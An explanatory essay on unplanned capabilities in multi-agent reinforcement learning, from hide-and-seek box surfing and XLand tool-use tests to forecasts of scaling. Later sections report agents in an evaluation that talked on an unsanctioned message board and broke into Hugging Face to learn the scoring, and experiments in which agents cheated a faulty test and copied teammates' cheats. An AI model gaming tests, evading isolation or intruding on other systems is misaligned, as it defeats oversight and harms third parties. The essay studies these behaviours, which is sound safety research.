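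The network can take in any number of objects, so it handles a tenth box the same way as the others. But the agents still had to fit more work into the same preparation phase. If there were four ramps, a hider that had learned a fixed routine for two would leave the other two for the seekers.

The hiders' reward is an imperfect measure of how well they coped with the unfamiliar arena. Extra ramps make the game harder even for a perfect hider, so some of the decline isn't due to unfamiliarity. The arena was also unfamiliar to the seekers, and if they played worse too, that would have raised the hiders' score. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing the hiders with others trained on four ramps from the start, with both groups facing the same seekers.

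### XLand's tool-use tests

DeepMind gave its agents a harder version of the problem, with no further training before most of the probe tasks. This is the record for tasks that call for tools:

| Task | What it requires | Did the agent ever earn reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Using objects to reach a target on a higher floor | No |
| Tool Use Gap 1 | Reaching an object across a gap in the floor | Yes |
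| Tool Use Gap 2 | The same, with a wider gap | No |
| Tasks with several inaccessible floors | Making more than one ramp | No |

The first row is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's film of an agent using a slab as a ramp. *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, an online discussion of the results, raises this problem. It asks whether DeepMind cherry-picked its clips, and notes that a chart in the company's announcement appears to show some reward on a level called "Tool use". One participant guesses that the agent can sometimes make one ramp but fails when it needs several.

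Stooke and colleagues don't say whether the filmed world is Tool Use Climb 1, but it probably isn't. The other two episodes they describe in detail, with the pyramid and the three cubes, don't match any of the 42 tasks on their list either, so they evidently filmed some episodes in unlisted worlds. Climb 1 might then be one of the tasks that need several ramps, and the "Tool use" level in the chart might be Gap 1. If the filmed world is Climb 1, the list is wrong, because DeepMind shows agents reaching the pyramid in several clips.

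If the two worlds are different, the agents could climb to a higher floor in one and never managed it in the other. We would expect this if success depended on a slab happening to land in the right place. A task with two ramps needs this kind of luck twice. Suppose, as a guess, that an agent has a 20% chance of making any one ramp in time. It would then make two at most 4% of the time, and less in practice because the first ramp uses up part of the episode. An agent may therefore fail tasks with several ramps just because it is bad at making ramps, so the failure doesn't show that it lacks a separate ability to plan.

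The success on Gap 1 is also doubtful evidence of tool use. Stooke and colleagues list the agent as receiving reward in the narrower gap task, but their discussion of failures includes "gap tasks" among those in which it never scored. Even if the list is right, the agent only had to come within a metre of the object. Depending on the width of the gap, it might have scored briefly from the edge or while falling, without building anything.

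### Falling into the chasm

In the gap tasks, the agent is supposed to bridge a chasm, but it falls in and is stuck there for the rest of the episode.

None of the training worlds had a place like this. An agent that fell off a ledge could always find a way back up, so a fall cost it only time. If getting back took five seconds, or about 37 steps, the discounted value of the reward ahead would drop to

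$$0.99^{37} \approx 0.69$$

of what it had been. That is a small price for trying a short cut that might work. In the chasm, the value drops to zero, but the agent has no experience from which it could have learned this. Stooke and colleagues write that agents seem to "assume that they cannot get trapped". The agent need not represent any such assumption, because training simply never gave it a reason to keep away from edges.

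This makes the gap tasks a poor test of whether the agent can build a bridge, since it may fall in and get trapped before it has tried. A railing along the edge, or a ramp out of the chasm, would let researchers test bridge-building without the agent getting trapped.

It also exposes a weakness in the agents' trial and error. Throwing objects around until something works is reasonable when the agents can recover from mistakes, as they could in the slab episode and the cube puzzle, but it works badly when the first mistake ends the attempt. The agent can't learn from the fall either, because nothing carries over to the next episode. DeepMind's later Adaptive Agent did meet dead ends in training, which gave it at least some reason to be careful.

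Adding chasms to the training worlds would presumably fix this failure, but training worlds will always leave something out. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach start from this point in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. Their benchmark, BuilderBench, is meant to offer so many possible interactions that training beforehand "could only ever cover a tiny slice" of them. They want agents that can solve tasks well beyond any they have practised, which they present as a goal for research on exploration, not as something agents already do.

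### Leading another player

Of the six hand-written tasks in which the final agent never scored, three require it to get another player to go somewhere. In Make Follow Easy, the other player follows the agent everywhere, so the agent only has to walk to a red floor and let the other player step onto it. Make Follow Hard uses a smaller target on higher ground, and in Sheep Herder the agent must get the other player to stand near certain objects.

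Stooke and colleagues say the agent failed because it lacked *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others want or believe, and because it never experimented on the other player.

The training tasks alone may explain this, though. Stooke and colleagues found that goals in the main test set that required another player to be on a particular floor were often impossible even for a human, because the other player had no reason to cooperate. Such tasks would seldom have passed the automatic filter during training, because the agent could not reliably beat random moves in them. An agent that almost never gains anything by trying to move other players has no reason to learn how, even if it can work out their goals.

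Further training fixed the problem quickly. The researchers trained the agent on Make Follow Easy alone for 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes, and afterwards it consistently led the other player to the red floor. That is 0.05% of the 200 billion steps in its original training, but still about 111,000 episodes, which would take five months to play at normal speed.

It isn't clear what the agent learned. An XLand world begins in the same state every time, and the other player always followed the agent. The agent could have learned to walk to the red floor in this one world without learning anything about followers. It already knew how to get to a floor when its goal was to stand there, and only had to do the same for a goal about the other player. It could have earned its first rewards by chance, by wandering across the red floor with the follower behind it.

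Testing the retrained agent on Make Follow Hard would show whether it had learned to lead. A better test would replace the follower with a player that runs away. If the agent had learned how the other player responds, it should approach from the far side and drive that player towards the floor. It would walk to the floor and wait there if it had only learned a route.

Extra training helped DeepMind's agent, although it had helped OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents little. In 2019, Baker and colleagues had predicted that agents would develop more reusable skills if they had to use them in more varied situations. The result fits that prediction, as XLand's agents had practised on millions of tasks. But the two experiments aren't a fair comparison, because DeepMind's agent kept playing in the same kind of world, with its goal written in the same language, whereas OpenAI's agents had misleading inputs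 and a new last layer.

### Changing the goal halfway through

The XLand agents coped much better with a new goal. When Stooke and colleagues tested an agent by changing its goal after one minute, starting with the old goal did not make it worse at the new one.

The researchers attribute much of this to the network's memory, which never receives the goal. Because the memory holds no old goal for the agent to forget, a new goal takes effect immediately.

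The hide-and-seek agents had no separate goal input because each role's goal never changed. Training therefore did not require the network to represent the goal separately from everything else. Adding such an input might have made the agents' building skills easier to reuse. If the same network had been trained to enclose itself, a teammate or a cylinder, depending on an instruction, it would have had to learn what those tasks have in common.

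The goal-change test was easy, though, because each goal had only one predicate and the other players never moved. It shows that an agent can switch from one simple goal to another, but not that it can reuse a skill it has just improvised. To test for reuse, researchers could wait until an agent had built and climbed a makeshift ramp, then give it a goal on a different floor that also had no way up, and see whether it built the second ramp faster than the first.

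## What do the results show about capabilities nobody planned?

Skills that don't transfer to new tasks can still surprise a game's designers. Baker and colleagues originally believed that ramp defence would be the last stage of hide-and-seek, because locking the ramps far from the fort seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. They had written the rules and already seen four stages, but they didn't foresee the next two, box surfing and surf defence.

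They then made a second forecast, that this game would probably produce no strategies beyond those six. The main run gives it little support. Surf defence appeared after 458 million games and the run ended before 500 million, which left only about 40 million games in which to see anything new. Box surfing had taken about 270 million games to appear after ramp defence. If new strategies turned up at random, once every 270 million games on average, the chance of seeing none in 40 million would be

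$$e^{-40/270} \approx 0.86$$

If the team had stopped training 40 million games after ramp defence appeared, it would have reported four stages and had just as much reason to think there were no new strategies left to find.

A better argument for the second forecast is that the seekers have nothing left to move once the hiders have locked every box and ramp. A seventh strategy would probably have to exploit another quirk of the simulator, and nobody can rule that out by looking at the list of objects in the arena.

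### A trap instead of a fort

In the food-protection game, the skill the designers expected never appeared, and the hiders learned a different one that served the same purpose. The score in this variant depends on food rather than hiding. Whenever one of the two seekers collects a food pellet, each seeker gains 3 points and each of the three hiders loses 3. Fifty pellets are scattered over a central square whose sides are two thirds as long as the arena's. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move during the first 100, and they can't move during the last 60, when the seekers collect the food. The hiders have seven long boxes they can use.

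Baker and colleagues designed this game to encourage large, complex forts, and expected the hiders to build one that covered as much of the food as possible. After about 70 billion samples of play, the hiders instead used a strategy that the team called "completely surprising". Two of them pushed the motionless seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. As soon as the seekers were in place, the third hider fetched a box to wall them in, without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes so that the seekers couldn't escape.

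Some geometry makes it less so. Let the arena's sides have length $L$. A fort around all the food needs walls with a total length of

$$4 \times \tfrac{2}{3}L \approx 2.7L$$

so each of the seven boxes would have to be 38% as long as the arena. A fort around half the food still needs about $1.9L$ of wall, and leaves pellets worth 75 points outside. A trap in a corner needs only two sides, because the arena's own walls supply the others. If each side is a tenth as long as the arena, the hiders need $0.2L$ of wall, and they protect every pellet. (The tenth is a guess.)

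The food covered almost half the arena and the seekers took up hardly any of it, so building around the seekers took far less work than building around the food. The designers could have worked this out before training began, but they were probably thinking of the hiders' usual solution, which was to build around whatever needed protecting.

This may also be why trapping isn't one of the six stages of ordinary hide-and-seek, where the seekers also can't move at the start. A fort in that game only has to hold a few hiders, so it needs about as much wall as a trap, and the hiders can build it without first pushing anyone across the arena.

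A behaviour that nobody foresaw can be quite dependable once training has produced it. The hiders learned to trap the seekers under three versions of one rule. In the main version, hiders lost a point for going too close to the arena wall after the preparation phase. When Baker and colleagues removed this penalty, trapping appeared after half as much play, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When they applied the penalty throughout the episode, trapping took twice as much play, and the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

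### Surprises and exploits

Other surprises depended on mistakes in the simulated world. In early versions without a boundary, hiders ran out of the arena, using boxes as shields. Some agents got rid of ramps by forcing them through the outer walls. Baker and colleagues described these and box surfing as "unwanted behaviors" and called for research into building environments without them.

Box surfing is an example of what researchers often call *specification gaming*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses a narrower definition of *reward hacking* that requires a flaw in how the work is graded. Box surfing doesn't meet that definition, because a seeker on a box really does see the hiders, which is what the score was supposed to measure. The flaw was in the physics, so the designers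 would have had to correct the movement rule, not the scoring rule.

The broad definition also covers too much, because it counts every solution the designers didn't think of as gaming. Trapping the seekers was as unintended as box surfing, but it broke no rules and didn't depend on a bug.

| Behaviour | Did the team expect it? | Did it appear? | Does it need a flaw in the simulated world? |
|---|---|---|---|
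| Small forts around the hiders | Yes | Yes | No |
| One large fort around scattered food | Yes | No | No |
| Trapping the seekers in a corner | No | Yes | No |
| Box surfing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pushing ramps through the outer walls | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI enclosed the arena to keep the hiders in, but it left box surfing alone and reported it as the fifth stage. If the team had corrected the movement rule that allowed surfing, the sequence would presumably have ended at four stages, since the sixth, surf defence, is only useful against surfers. Two of the six stages therefore depend on a flaw in that rule, which makes them poor evidence of skills that would be useful to a robot in the real world. They are still good evidence that, during training, agents can find possibilities that their designers missed, and this matters more for anyone worried about unplanned capabilities.

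### Undiscovered possibilities and open-ended growth

The simulator allowed box surfing from the first game, but the agents took 380 million games to find it. Training did not make anything new possible. This is a much weaker result than *open-ended* growth, in which new strategies keep making further ones possible without limit.

Hide-and-seek was a little like that. Seekers learned to use ramps after hiders built forts, then boxes after hiders locked the ramps. But Baker and colleagues conceded that the space of strategies was "inherently bounded", and noted that other researchers could extend the simulator. Danny Lange, then vice president of AI at the game company Unity Technologies, was impressed and asked in Quanta Magazine whether agents with more tools would "invent a ladder". They could not do so in this game, however long they trained, unless someone at OpenAI first added an action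 for joining objects.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents adapting to each other "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Baker told Benson that agents in a far more complex world might solve problems that people can't yet solve. But he told Quanta Magazine that the hide-and-seek agents were very far from anything he would consider intelligent.

The timing of the six stages doesn't suggest accelerating growth. The seekers needed 75 million games to learn to counter forts and 270 million to counter locked ramps. The hiders needed 10 million games to counter ramp use and 78 million to counter surfing. Each team took several times longer to learn its second counterstrategy than its first, but two per team are too few to establish a trend.

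Joel Leibo, a DeepMind researcher who helped develop the idea of autocurricula, gave Quanta Magazine a biological example of the lasting environmental change that hide-and-seek lacks. Billions of years ago, tiny organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen, a permanent change that allowed much larger organisms to evolve. In hide-and-seek, a hider's fort disappears when the game ends and the next game begins with the same kinds of boxes and ramps, so only the policies carry anything forward.

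### The "GPT-1" of agents?

In XLand, DeepMind varied the games instead. Its announcement grouped the hide-and-seek agents with DeepMind's own AlphaZero as systems that had to learn each game separately. Some readers thought the XLand agents were the start of something much larger.

Daniel Kokotajlo shared DeepMind's XLand announcement in a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, and called the agent the "GPT-1" of goal-directed artificial general intelligence. GPT-1 was the first and weakest of OpenAI's GPT language models. GPT-3, two versions later, could attempt a wide range of tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Kokotajlo expected that two more papers and a few more tenfold increases in computing power would produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents.

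Another forum member replied that the agents were general only in a limited sense. XLand's physics never changed, and its goals could only combine true-or-false statements about particular objects. They couldn't include "all" or "some", as in "put all the pyramids on the grey floor". Kokotajlo answered that humans and their ancestors also evolved under a single set of physical laws. He offered to bet that agents with networks ten times larger, trained for ten times longer on goals with "all" and "some", would handle them decently. The critic was tempted by the bet but thought it hard to define. The critic also argued that generality should be judged by how much of a test is new to the agent, and the agents had practised XLand's physics an enormous number of times.

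Rohin Shah predicted that the existing agents would fail if asked to bring all the pyramids together, since no training goal had used the word "all". Kokotajlo could have agreed, because his bet was about agents that had trained on such goals. He also wrote that the agents did not seem exactly smart. So they disagreed much less about what DeepMind had built than about what the same method would produce at a larger scale.

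In *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization*, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner agreed that XLand, like GPT, was a proof of concept, since both projects had achieved fairly general abilities by using enough computing power. But language models train on text in the same languages people later use with them, whereas XLand is very different from any real environment. To predict what larger XLand agents could do in the real world, researchers would also need to know how quickly the computing power needed for training rises as the problems become more complex.

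A simple count shows why the cost might rise quickly. Suppose an agent has no memory and always takes the same action in a given situation with a given goal. With $A$ actions, $S$ situations and $G$ goals, the number of possible policies is

$$A^{S \times G}$$

For 10 actions, 100 situations and 10 goals, that is $10^{1000}$. Doubling the number of actions raises it to about $10^{1301}$, but doubling the goals raises it to $10^{2000}$. Meulemans and colleagues stressed that this probably greatly overstates the difficulty, because a neural network can treat similar situations alike. They proposed measuring the difficulty by training agents on problems of varying complexity and recording how much computation each needed. Since DeepMind had not released XLand, they suggested that other researchers start with simple two-dimensional worlds.

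Companies have since built capable general agents by training language models first on human text and then with reinforcement learning, rather than by building a larger XLand. Kokotajlo was right to expect much more general agents, but his critic's doubts about fixed physics and a narrow language of goals help explain why the successful approach started with much richer data.

### From boxes to real computers

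In 2019, Baker told Quanta Magazine that running tens, hundreds or thousands of agents together would be a challenge. By July 2026, OpenAI was running more than a thousand language-model agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the incident. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

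METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days. Their main aim seems to have been finding out how the evaluation was scored.

This resembles box surfing, because in both cases the environment allowed something its designers had not intended, and the agents used it. But a surfing seeker could affect only a simulated arena, whereas these agents got into another company's computers. OpenAI's point about a bounded space of strategies offers little reassurance here, because nobody can list everything an agent might do with a computer and a network connection the way they could list an arena's nine boxes and two ramps.

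The agents also started with very different knowledge. The hide-and-seek network began with random numbers, so every strategy had to occur at least partly by accident before training could reinforce it. A language model has learned from text in which people describe break-ins, message boards and ways to cheat on tests, so it can put together a plan with many steps that it has never been rewarded for. The language-model agents can also write to each other, so one agent's discovery can reach the others at once. Hiders and seekers could not send messages, and a new strategy spread among them only as training changed the network they shared.

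It is less clear how much the message board influenced the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent probably found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. Agents that read the board would then have misbehaved more than the rest even if reading it had no effect. To measure the influence, researchers have to choose which agents see the board.

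### Cheating that spreads without training

Vaid did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so training can't have spread the behaviour. A single entry in the shared record was enough to spread it, whereas a new strategy in hide-and-seek needed millions of games to become common.

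Agents in teams also cheated before they had anyone to copy: 33% did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a line in the teams' instructions, under which any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that line, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when Vaid left it out. Like the rule that let agents propel themselves off the ground, the line was a detail that the designer might easily have thought harmless, but it changed what the agents did.

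Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or it may show them how to pass a test that correct code can't pass. Both probably contribute. The line about acceptance increased cheating without showing any method, so permission must matter. But permission can hardly explain why 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every one.

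Vaid also suggests that language models conform to a group because they learned from human text, in which people do the same. This is plausible, but the experiments can't test it because every model in them learned from human text. The models also behaved very differently from each other. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so learning from human text does not by itself determine whether a model conforms.

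In the largest experiments, Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. About 21 agents cheated in that first round, but at most six could have seen the planted cheat, so most of the early cheating must have had other causes. One may have been seeing honest code fail, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, and none did when the record was empty.

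The cheating habit did not always last. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. A hider that has learned to lock ramps will do so in every later game because the skill is in its weights, whereas the habit Vaid's agents picked up seems to have depended mostly on what they could still see.

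These experiments show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the other agents around it. A developer that tested the same models one at a time would have seen little cheating. The experiments can't show how often language models surprise their developers, because Vaid expected cheating and built the faulty tests to measure it.

### Predicting what training will spread

Baker and colleagues had no way to calculate which behaviours would become common. Researchers have recently begun to develop such methods for language models. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how reinforcement learning changes traits that the reward doesn't target. A trait can spread just because it tends to occur in the same answers as success. Their mathematics leads to the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, it is

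$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it does not, $w$ is the attempt's weight in training, and the bars mean averages. If attempts with the trait tend to receive more weight, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training.

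The equation also helps explain how box surfing could catch a team by surprise. In an invented example, a seeker rides a box in one game out of a thousand, and training gives those games three times the weight of the others. After one round of training, the share rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, which nobody would notice. At the same advantage, it passes two thirds after seven rounds, though OpenAI's algorithm changes the policy much more gradually. Before the hiders began locking ramps far away, riding a box gave seekers no particular advantage, so the covariance would have been close to zero and the trait would not have spread.

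Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that.

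If a model practises one kind of problem 1,000 times, a trick that suits only that problem gets as much practice as a general strategy. If it practises 100 kinds of problem ten times each, each special trick is practised only ten times, while the general strategy is still practised 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an online post with a simplified mathematical model, also concludes that variety favours general strategies, and estimates how much variety is needed. In that mathematical model, each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

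The two experiments fit this pattern loosely. Hide-and-seek agents practised a single game and learned strategies that suited it. XLand agents practised millions of tasks, and in many of them it helps to move objects around until the goal is met. DeepMind did not measure how common this behaviour was at different points in training, so nobody can check the prediction against its results.

All these methods can track a trait only after someone has named it, and they describe how it spreads once some attempts show it. If no seeker has ever ridden a box, $z$ is always 0, and the Price equation predicts no change. OpenAI's team could have counted how often a seeker moved while gripping the box beneath it, and might then have seen the count rise well before surfing became common. But its statistics measured only how far the boxes moved, because nobody had yet thought that a seeker might ride one.
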